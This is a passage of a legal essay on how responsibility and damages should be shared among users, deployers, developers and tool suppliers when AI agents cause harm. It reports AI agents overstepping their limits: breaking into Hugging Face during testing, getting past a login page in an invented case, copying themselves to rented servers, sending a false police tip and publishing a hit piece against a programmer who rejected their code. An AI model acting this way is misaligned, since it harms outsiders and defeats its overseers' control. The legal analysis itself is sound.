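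The false tip that Anthropic's models sent to the police during testing, which Stanciuc reported, raises the same problem of intent. Laws against false reports generally punish people who know that what they are reporting is untrue, and if nobody at Anthropic asked for the tip, no person had that knowledge. Unlike Hugging Face, which has a security team and could investigate for itself, somebody named in a false tip might never learn that an AI agent had sent it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force would treat both incidents alike, because its October 2026 demand for reports and repair does not depend on intent or carelessness. The demand for repair is close to strict liability, and the demand for reports resembles Albania's duty to warn ships about the mines. Neither demand gives Hugging Face or a wrongly accused person a right to sue.

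For the break-in itself, the tests give these results:

| Test | Is OpenAI responsible? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No | OpenAI told the agents to attack only the programs it had assigned |
| Effective control | Probably not | OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over |
| Overall control | Doubtful | The agents organised themselves, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart |
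| Complete dependence, with acts beyond authority | Yes | The agents depended on OpenAI and were trying to pass its test |
| Due diligence | Very probably | OpenAI resumed the tests after several warnings, without monitoring the agents' reasoning |
| Strict liability | Yes, if a rule covers such tests | OpenAI's agents caused the damage |

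## Dividing responsibility along a supply chain

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so the tests were needed only to determine whether it was responsible. In most supply chains, several companies each control part of what an AI agent does, and the tests' results differ most in those cases. When two or more companies are responsible for the same loss, a court also has to decide how much each of them pays.

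### A purchasing agent and four companies

In an invented example, a hotel chain (the user) asks a purchasing service for the lowest price on 10,000 mattresses. The company that runs the service (the deployer) has set up a team of AI agents under a coordinating program. The agents run on a developer's model and visit websites with a browser tool from another company. One agent gets past the login page of a mattress maker's staff site to find the lowest price its sales staff may accept. While copying the price files, the agent corrupts the order records, and the mattress maker loses $1,000,000.

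In the simplest version, everybody was careful. The hotel chain asked only for a low price, the deployer gave the agents only what they needed for shopping, and the developer had tested the model thoroughly and was running it on its own servers. Now change one fact at a time:

- The hotel chain hints at the method. It adds that the real prices are on the staff site, where it knows it has no account.
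- The deployer gives the agents a command line, which nobody needs to buy mattresses, and the agent uses it to get past the login page.
- The developer's own tests had shown that the model tries to get around login pages that block its task, but it warned none of its customers.
- The developer has published the model's weights, and the deployer runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can neither watch it nor stop it.

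No court has applied the borrowed tests to companies like these. By analogy, they would make the following parties responsible:

| Version of the facts | Instructions or effective control | Overall control | AI agent as part of its deployer | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody was careful | Nobody | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody |
| The user hinted at the method | User, probably | Deployer | Deployer | User |
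| The deployer gave needless permissions | Nobody | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| The developer knew of the tendency and gave no warning | Nobody | Deployer | Deployer | Developer |
| The model's weights are public | Nobody | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody, unless publishing them was careless |

Overall control and deployer attribution always make the deployer responsible, because the deployer organised the team and put it into service. The deployer is equally responsible whether it was careful or carelessly gave out command-line access. That leaves the developer with little reason to disclose its test results unless its customers can recover their losses from it.

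The developer answers only under due diligence, which follows the blame more closely than the other tests.

The tool supplier is not in the table because its browser performed only ordinary browser functions. The supplier would be responsible for carelessness if, for example, it had ignored reports that AI agents were using the browser to probe login pages.

### Several wrongdoers in international law

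Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in the version annexed to a General Assembly resolution, covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may pursue each of them but cannot recover more than it lost, and a state that pays may still claim against the others.

Nauru used this approach before the Commission finished the Articles. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered the island while miners stripped it of phosphate, and Nauru sued only Australia. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead without the other two. Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars, and the other two governments later contributed 12 million each.

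Article 47 fits the mattress case less well because it requires the "same" wrongful act, and under due diligence the careless deployer and the silent developer each commit a separate wrong. The International Law Commission's commentary says that when separate wrongs cause the same damage, each state is responsible for its own conduct. This rule doesn't settle how much each state has to pay.

The International Court of Justice has supported both full and divided responsibility. In *Corfu Channel*, it ordered Albania to pay Britain's whole claim of £843,947, although nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines. In its 2022 judgment on Uganda's war damage in the Congo, it said that when several wrongdoers cause an injury, one may sometimes have to repair all of it, and at other times a court should divide the responsibility.

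The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) use the idea of an "indivisible injury", which several wrongdoers contributed to and nobody can divide between them. The corrupted order records are an example, since no particular share of them is due to the missing warning. But suppose the break-in cost $700,000 and the deployer then ignored an alarm for two days while the damage grew by $300,000. A court could hold the deployer alone liable for the additional $300,000.

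### Is a developer more like a helper?

Neither control test suits a company that supplies a model and leaves others to use it, but international law also has a rule about helpers. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knew the circumstances of the act, and if the act would have been wrongful had the helper committed it. According to a summary of the Commission's commentary by the Nuhanovic Foundation, which supports war victims seeking reparation, the helper must intend the act to happen and its help must contribute significantly, though it need not be essential.

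This describes a developer much better than the control test does. The developer would answer for its own decision to supply the model, without anyone having to show that it organised or directed anything. If the model did most of the technical work of a break-in, the developer could hardly deny that it had contributed significantly.

Showing that the developer knew is much harder. Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies an ally with potential targets chosen by AI, which the ally attacks without adequate human approval. The supplying state becomes responsible once it is aware of the unlawful attacks, for instance because the mistakes keep recurring. By analogy, a developer would not answer for the first break-in by a customer's AI agents, but it would if it kept serving that customer after several complaints. Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 operators' accounts after it discovered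 their espionage campaign, which is roughly what such a rule would require.

A developer that knows only that its model has a bad tendency is a harder case. Boutin reads Article 16 as requiring actual knowledge. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* would also cover a helper that "should have known", which brings the rule close to due diligence. According to Just Security, lawyers have long disagreed about whether knowledge is enough or the helper must intend the wrong, partly because Article 16 and its commentary seem inconsistent. If intent is required, the rule will reach almost no developers, because they want fees from their customers and have no interest in helping them commit break-ins.

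The help must also be closely enough connected to the wrong. According to Just Security, Article 16 probably does not cover aid that merely frees up a government's resources for abuses elsewhere, since otherwise states could assist only blameless partners. Similarly, a fraudster who uses a model for bookkeeping has more time for fraud, but the developer has not meaningfully helped with the fraud.

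A larger problem is that the developer can be responsible for helping only if someone else committed a wrong. If the hotel chain hinted at the break-in, it is the wrongdoer and the developer may have helped it. If nobody wanted the break-in, the only candidate for wrongdoer is the AI agent, which cannot commit a wrong, so a court would have to treat the break-in as the deployer's act before it could find that the developer helped. Article 16 mentions only help to other states, and lawyers writing in Just Security still debate whether it extends even to armed groups.

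American law has a more flexible version. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points to section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the tort-law counterpart of the *Restatement* on agency. Section 876 makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's breach of duty, the kind of claim that failed against Twitter in *Taamneh*. It also covers people who substantially help to bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own. This second rule suits the developer that gave no warning, because its silence can be the breach even if it knew nothing about this deployer's plans.

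Article 16 is therefore a better rule than either control test for a developer that keeps serving a customer it knows is breaking into computers. Due diligence is an even better rule for a developer that keeps quiet about a defect. A helper would also normally owe less than the main wrongdoer, because a helper's responsibility is ancillary to the wrong itself, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of a paper by the international lawyer Harriet Moynihan.

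### The whole $1,000,000 or a share of it

Suppose the deployer gave the agents a command line, the developer kept quiet about its tests, the hotel chain dismissed a message mentioning the staff site, and the tool supplier ignored reports of misuse. A court puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the developer, 15% on the hotel chain and 5% on the tool supplier.

Under proportional liability, each company owes the mattress maker only its own share. Under full liability, which lawyers call joint and several liability, the mattress maker can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one company, which can then recover the others' shares from them. If every company can pay, each ends up paying its own share under either rule.

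The rules differ on who covers the share of a company that can't pay. If the deployer has only $100,000, it falls $400,000 short of its share. The last column below assumes that the law divides this shortfall among the other three companies in proportion to their fault. Without such a rule, the company that the mattress maker chose to sue might have to bear all of it.

| Who bears the loss | Share of fault | Proportional liability | Full liability |
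|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $540,000 |
| Hotel chain | 15% | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| Tool supplier | 5% | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Mattress maker | None | $400,000 | $0 |

Full liability seems the better rule when the victim is a stranger to the supply chain. It looks unfair to the developer, which pays $240,000 for somebody else's carelessness, but proportional liability makes the mattress maker pay $400,000 for it. The mattress maker did nothing wrong and never chose to deal with the deployer. The developer chose to deal with the deployer and could have insisted that its customers carry insurance. The tool supplier has the best objection to full liability, because it might have to pay the whole $1,000,000 first and then pursue three other companies for $950,000. A legislature could meet that objection by limiting minor contributors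 to their own shares.

American states compromise in different ways. California generally imposes full liability for economic losses such as this one and proportional liability for harms such as pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant usually owes more than its share only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility. None of the four companies bears that much, so the mattress maker would probably be $400,000 short there.

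In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Garry Gabison and Patrick Xian expect courts to lean towards holding each provider fully liable when AI agents from different providers work together. They explain that a court could divide the loss according to each provider's contribution, but that judges dislike doing so because contributions are hard to estimate. If a court cannot separate the causes, it makes each party liable for the whole loss, which avoids a dispute between experts.

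They advise the companies to divide liability by contract in advance, perhaps according to the value of each contract. This would not bind the mattress maker, but it could settle who reimburses whom once somebody has compensated it. But the price of a component may be a poor guide to its danger, since a browser tool that costs two dollars a month can do as much damage as a model that costs two thousand.

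Gabison and Xian also warn against putting all liability on whoever provides the coordinating agent, because the providers of the agents below it would then have no reason to improve them. They add that when an AI agent recruits other agents, the company's failure looks more like negligent supervision than negligent selection. The deployer in the mattress case could therefore be at fault for an outside agent that none of its staff chose.

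### How to set the percentages

The 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% above are invented, and a real court would need a way to set the shares. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping the case as an "Operational Agency Graph". Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows between the points represent influence, such as a design choice or a prompt. The court gives each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight. The weight is heavier if the influence pushed the AI agent towards an unlawful goal, if the harm was foreseeable, or if the influence involved a lack of reasonable care. The court then traces the harm back through the AI agents to the people and companies behind them.

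In the main example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and an AI agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user bears light responsibility, especially if the system never disclosed that it had started other agents. The developer bears heavy responsibility because it rewarded speed over legal compliance and its tests had revealed the copying. If the user instead tells the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both bear heavy responsibility. The hotel chain's hint in the mattress case would have a similar effect.

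The map helps ensure that a court considers everybody. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to a lawsuit over SafeRent, a company whose software scored prospective tenants and allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim against a landlord that had used the scores, because landlords cannot outsource their duties under housing law. On the map, the landlord gets its own arrow for choosing the software, as the deployer would for choosing the model.

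But the map does not produce percentages. Suppose the arrows from the developer and the deployer are heavy and the hotel chain's is light. If each heavy arrow counts as 3 and the light one as 1, the hotel chain owes one seventh of the loss, or about $143,000. If each heavy arrow counts as 5, it owes one eleventh, or about $91,000. Mukherjee and Chang allow courts to use either kind of scale and leave the calibration, which is the hard part of the decision, to the judge or jury.

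Yao concentrates on where the AI agent departed from the job its user had authorised. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action as a matter of people having plans that fit together. A court would look at the specific harmful step and ask:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does an ordinary chain of means and ends connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the AI agent's permissions?
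- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, an AI agent's user wanted to speak, or at least have meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had not approved it. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. That person is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without confirmation. The same comparison would help the hotel chain, at least if it gave no hint.

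Suppose instead that the purchasing agent had started mining cryptocurrency on the mattress maker's servers. That would not help it buy mattresses, even indirectly. Yao would treat the mining like an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. He would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The framework is practical in that a judge can check whether an AI agent had to ask before taking a risky step without understanding how the model works. But the comparison with contractors is incomplete, because the victim of a human contractor can sue the contractor. Yao assigns that liability to "the developer or deployer" but does not say how to divide it between them, and in the mattress case the two bear 80% of the fault. The framework also treats similar losses differently. A careful developer could owe nothing for a break-in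 aimed at finding prices and everything for one aimed at mining cryptocurrency, although the mattress maker might lose $1,000,000 either way.

Think-tank researchers have proposed borrowing from the law on self-driving cars. Under two British statutes, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, liability moves away from the person in the car when it is driving itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts AI agents into five levels on a similar principle. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to the developers. At level 5, the agent decides almost everything, and developers bear most of the responsibility.

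The purchasing agent would probably be at level 4 or 5, so the hotel chain's share of the responsibility would be small. But Interface uses "developer" for everyone who builds the model, supplies the software around it or shapes what it can do, and would often hold them all jointly responsible. The mattress maker then wouldn't have to find out who did what, but the developer, the deployer and the tool supplier would be left to argue about it afterwards.

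Insurance is the more useful part of the British model. After a crash, the insurer compensates the victim and then recovers the money from whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm. An insurer could pay the mattress maker $1,000,000 within weeks, then spend three years disputing with the four companies over who should reimburse it. However, British law already requires motorists to have insurance, and nobody has to insure a purchasing agent. Britain also requires official authorisation before a self-driving car may use the roads. A passenger can rely on that approval, whereas the hotel chain has to judge the purchasing agent for itself.

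### Published weights and lost control

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its share of responsibility should depend on what it did before publication and on any warnings it gave later. The deployer should be responsible for the monitoring that the developer can no longer do.

Another company may also download the developer's weights, train the model to stop refusing suspicious requests, and publish the altered version, which the deployer then uses. If the original model would have refused to break into the staff site, most of the developer's share of responsibility should move to whoever removed the refusals.

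A developer that discovers the tendency after publication cannot recall the model, but it can post a warning on the download page at almost no cost. American product liability law sometimes requires sellers to warn customers about dangers they discover after a sale, depending partly on whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning. Developers often don't know who has downloaded their weights, so they should not have to write to every deployer, but they should still post a notice where future deployers will see it.

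A deployer can also lose control. If its purchasing agent copied itself to a rented server and kept running there, the deployer might be unable to stop it. If less control simply meant less liability, the deployer would then benefit from having let the agent rent servers. Interface recognises the same danger for users, who might carelessly use very autonomous agents because they expect to be "off the hook". The better approach is to examine what the deployer did when it last had control, which was when it gave the agent permission to rent servers.

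### An AI agent attacks a programmer

A case from February 2026 shows how quickly a real supply chain becomes unclear. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) explains that Shambaugh rejected it under a new rule that every contribution needs a human contact who can take responsibility for it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time. The post described Shambaugh as insecure and afraid of competition.

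The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces much of what the operator wrote. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared.

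Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI at 5%. Under effective control, the outcome depends on which account is true, because the operator probably answers for the attack only if they directed it. This matters much less under the other tests that fit. If the agent counts as part of its deployer, the operator answers for the post whether or not they directed it. Under due diligence, the operator was careless to let an agent publish claims about a real person without review, and more careless to keep it running afterwards.

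Others besides the operator may share responsibility. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for building AI agents that act for long periods without supervision. A text file set the agent's personality, with lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" OpenClaw's default version of that file contains an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines appeared. The operator should bear more responsibility if they wrote those lines. If the agent added them, some responsibility arguably belongs to whoever designed OpenClaw to allow this, although the operator chose to keep the default.

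HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for a system that can produce such statements, and thinks the second may suit cases where no human decided what to say. But several parties built this system. Yao would divide the episode into three stages: the operator gave the agent a lawful job, the agent drifted from it when it wrote the attack, and the system let it publish without confirmation. The operator's share of responsibility would depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs.

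Assigning a share to the developers is even harder. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing, and Shambaugh may be unable to tell whose model wrote the post. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet from one gun hit him in the eye. The injured man could not prove who had fired it, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he had not. Both hunters had been careless, however, whereas supplying a general-purpose model is not careless in itself, so Shambaugh would first have to show that each developer had done something wrong, such as ignoring evidence that its model retaliates against people who obstruct it.

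He would also have to show that the post was unlawful. American law generally protects opinions, and calling somebody insecure may be only an opinion, though the agent's posts also contained factual errors. If he won, he would still have to find the operator, who probably owes the largest share of the damages. Under proportional liability, he could not collect that share while the operator stayed anonymous. Under full liability, he could collect it from any developer that was also at fault, even one whose own share was only 5%.

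## What can be proved, and whom people hold responsible

Any scheme for dividing damages assumes that the claimant can find the other parties and prove what each did, and Scott Shambaugh might be unable to do either.

### The control tests in court

According to *Error 404* (Shrivastava, 2022), no claimant has ever satisfied the effective control test before the International Court of Justice, and few if any have satisfied it elsewhere. This is true of cases about armed groups with their own leaders and aims, such as the contras and the Bosnian Serb army. In a 2005 case that Álvarez Ortega (2015) reviews, the Court accepted that Uganda had trained and supported the MLC, a Congolese rebel movement, but found no convincing evidence that Uganda controlled how the rebels used that help.

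A state's part in a particular operation can be proved. Nicaragua convinced the International Court of Justice that the men who mined its harbours were acting on American instructions. Lawyers may classify that as instructions rather than effective control, but Nicaragua still needed the kind of evidence that effective control requires, about who ran a particular operation.

The overall control test has a better record. After *Tadić*, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal also found that Croatia had overall control of Bosnian Croat forces, though, as in *Tadić*, they were only deciding whether a war was international. Rowe (2025), in *In Search of Lost Crime*, wants the International Court of Justice to adopt the test for armed conflicts, partly because it is easier to meet when evidence is scarce. A claimant can piece together evidence of years of pay, supplies and joint planning from many sources,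 but a single order may leave no trace.

Claimants who could not prove control have won by showing that a state failed to prevent harm. In 2005, the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its lack of vigilance over rebel groups in Ituri, a district it was occupying. Two years later, it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. This suggests that anyone suing over an AI agent should plead carelessness as well as attribution.

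There is also little case law because governments seldom bring such cases. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical attribution (working out who did it), political attribution (publicly blaming them) and legal attribution, the only kind that can establish a breach of international law. Governments often blame a state publicly without going further. International courts usually cannot hear a case unless both states consent, and there is no settled standard of proof. Influential states such as the United States and the United Kingdom may also prefer not to create legal rules that others could use against their own cyber operations.

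Governments can accuse each other without showing much evidence. In a position collected by CCDCOE, Canada says a state need not publish the basis for an attribution. Shrivastava reports that the United States argues burdens and standards of proof may matter in court but do not apply when a state decides for itself how to respond. The wholesaler in the price-collecting case must show evidence, because it needs a court to order somebody to pay.

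A claimant in a domestic civil court would face a lower standard of proof than Bosnia did at the International Court of Justice. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, and in *Corfu Channel* it let Britain rely on inference only because the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. A civil court normally asks only whether a fact is more likely than not. The state-responsibility tests could therefore be easier to satisfy in a domestic court than their international record suggests, provided that the claimant can get the evidence.

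### Who holds the evidence

The table applies the tests by analogy to the wholesaler's claim.

| Test | What the wholesaler must show | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Somebody asked for the break-in | Prompts and later messages | User and deployer |
| Effective control | Somebody directed or approved this login | System prompt, approval records, log of the run | Deployer |
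| Overall control | The firm equipped a group of AI agents and helped organise its work | Configuration, permissions, task assignments | Deployer |
| AI agent as part of its deployer | The agent was the firm's and was doing its work | Account and server records, the assigned task | Deployer and hosting company |
| Due diligence | A party should have known of the risk and omitted a reasonable precaution | Safety tests, incident reports, permissions, alerts, monitoring records | Developer for the tests, deployer for most of the rest |

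A developer that hosts the model may have copies of the prompts and outputs, but one that published the model's weights usually has neither. The wholesaler has only its own server logs, which show when somebody logged in, the password they used, what they asked for and their network address. That address may belong to a cloud company with a million customers, and the logs may not show that the visitor was software.

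Treating the AI agent as part of its deployer requires the least evidence. The wholesaler has to trace the agent to the firm and show roughly what it was doing, but does not have to show what anybody intended or what the safety tests found. This is a practical advantage of the test, whether or not it is fair to small deployers.

Courts can help with the tracing. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973), a company knew that somebody was importing a chemical in breach of its patent, but only the customs authorities knew who. The House of Lords ordered them to disclose the names. A court might likewise order a cloud company to identify its customer.

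Getting the firm's internal records is harder. An American court will generally make a defendant hand over relevant documents, but only if the claim is plausible enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, and the wholesaler may need the documents to make it plausible. By then the firm may have deleted its logs. The records can also be too long for people to read, which is why METR used AI agents to get through much of the Hugging Face evidence.

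### Shifting the burden of proof

In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies and argued that, without them, Serbia should have to disprove the allegations. The Court refused both requests, partly because Bosnia had so much other evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. A wholesaler has no comparable source of evidence, so it has a stronger argument for shifting the burden of proof.

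Domestic courts have shifted the burden of proof for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. By the same reasoning, if the market-research firm kept no log of its AI agent's run, a court could assume the log would have hurt the firm's case, because otherwise deployers would be safer keeping no logs.

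*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is closer to a case involving several companies. A patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not know which doctor or nurse had hurt him, so the court required everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments to explain what they had done. A court could similarly require the developer, the firm and the furniture shop to explain their parts in the break-in. But the doctors and nurses had undertaken to care for the patient, whereas the companies are strangers to the wholesaler. An AI agent can also break in without anyone having been careless, so it is less reasonable to infer carelessness from the break-in alone.

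The European Union's new product liability rules let a court presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, but California's AB 316 does not change the burden of proof.

Shifting the burden of proof works best for facts that good records can settle. If the firm blocked outside passwords, it can easily prove that it did. It would be much less fair to make the developer prove that another month of testing would not have revealed the model's tendency, because no record could show that. The best rule would therefore make each company prove what it did with the things it controlled, and leave the wholesaler to prove its own losses.

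### Logs and identifiers

Suppose the firm's AI agent had passed part of the job to a second company's agent, which then used a third company's agent. Experts put the chance that the first agent found the password at 40%, the second at 35% and the third at 25%. If the wholesaler must show that a particular agent more likely than not found the password, it loses against all three companies, even though everyone agrees that one of the agents found it.

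Srinivasan argues that agents from different companies generally leave too little record of what passed between them, and would require a log at every handoff showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and which developer built it. With that log, the wholesaler could see that the second agent had supplied the password and whether the first had asked for it.

A log is of little use if nobody can tell who is behind "agent 2", so Srinivasan also wants every agent to have an identity that others can verify. As with signed certificates, a registry could check who a company is and issue it a digital key. The company's agent would sign its messages with the key, and anyone who receives a message could check the signature. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026 and has examined how existing identity standards could apply. OpenTelemetry,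 an open-source project, has published common formats for recording what agents do. Srinivasan thinks much of the technology is taking shape but a legal requirement to use it is missing.

The proposal links each agent to its developer, but the wholesaler's best claim may be against the deployer that granted the permissions. An identifier should therefore name at least the deployer. The registry could keep private individuals' names confidential unless a court ordered their release. Shambaugh could then have asked a court for the operator's name, though he might still not have identified the operator if they had registered under a false name.

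An identifier is like a car's number plate, which leads to the registered keeper but does not show who was driving or whether they drove badly. A hijacked AI agent would still carry its deployer's identifier. An agent that logs in with a stolen password might present no identifier, and the wholesaler's website would treat it as an ordinary employee. Websites could turn away recognisable AI agents that have no identifier, but this would mostly stop agents that are not trying to pass as human.

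Logs can show that the firm instructed the agent, in its system prompt, to try any password it found, but not whether the developer should have trained the model differently or how much of the loss each company should bear. Srinivasan recognises that logs cannot settle how to divide the loss and wants legislators to choose a rule. One option is to presume that whoever built the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The wholesaler would then have an obvious company to sue, and that company would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

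### Whom ordinary people blame

Even with complete records, somebody has to decide which of many contributors caused the harm. Judges and juries often rely on common sense for this, so it is useful to know how ordinary people judge causation when AI agents are involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States.

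Participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at an invented bank, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. The ratings did not have to add up to 100. The first experiment had 50 participants, the second about 160, and the other three recruited 160 each. These are some of the average ratings for causation:

| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
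|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| User asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | Not mentioned |
| User told the AI to hack, and the developer had ignored its own safety tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |

When the user ordered the hack, participants saw the user as the main cause, similar to the result the effective control test would give. The effect size was 0.52, meaning that the average gap between the ratings for the user and the AI was about half the standard deviation of those gaps. When the user asked only for money, participants saw the AI as the main cause, with an effect size of 0.69. They also blamed the user more when the user ordered the hack (0.96) and the AI more when the AI chose it (0.48). Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant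 difference.

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a man carried out the hack. Participants now rated the man as the greater cause even when the AI had ordered him to hack the bank. When the instruction was only to make money, they rated his causation above 90 and the AI's below 30. They evidently expect people, more than software, to refuse a bad order.

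The fourth experiment added a developer. When the developer had ignored its own tests, participants rated it well above the AI as a cause (an effect of 0.84) and not significantly below the user who had ordered the hack. They also thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In another version, the user asked only for money and the developer had skipped proper safety tests. Participants gave the developer and the AI similar ratings for causation, while the user's rating was about 38, compared with 51 when the story did not mention a developer.

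The user's rating also fell when the story merely described the AI in more detail. The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money now averaged 25 for causation, half the earlier figure, despite having done the same thing. A lawyer defending the furniture shop therefore has reason to explain every component of the AI agent to the jury.

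Carro and Lagnado regard the results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI chose the harmful method. People do respond this way, but philosophers worry about whether holding those humans responsible is fair. The developer in these stories had always done something wrong, so the experiments do not show whether people would blame a careful developer. None of the stories included a separate deployer either, so they reveal little about the market-research firm.

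Judgements like these show what people are likely to accept, not what the law should be. If the law followed the second row of the table, it would place most of the responsibility on the AI, which cannot pay the bank anything. The findings are more useful as a warning to legislators that many jurors may find it unjust to make deployers pay for acts nobody ordered. Such a rule may still be sensible, but its supporters will have to explain it.

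### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts look mainly to developers and governments to address the risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 as part of a project at MIT. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

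Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. The experts rated users as moderately responsible at most. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it, like the wholesaler, mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the survey, calls this mismatch a "responsibility gap". This differs from the philosophers' gap, since the experts readily named who was responsible.

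Survey respondents judged who should deal with a risk, not who should pay after a particular break-in. A regulator, for example, can have a strong duty to prevent break-ins without owing the wholesaler any money. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Developers have most of the specialised skills, so part of their high rating follows from the definition.

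Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, measures by deployers or users would come too late or be too small. That is plausible for an AI system that helps somebody build a weapon, because one careless deployer among thousands could be enough to let it happen. The argument is much less convincing in the wholesaler's case, where a password block at the market-research firm would have prevented the harm.
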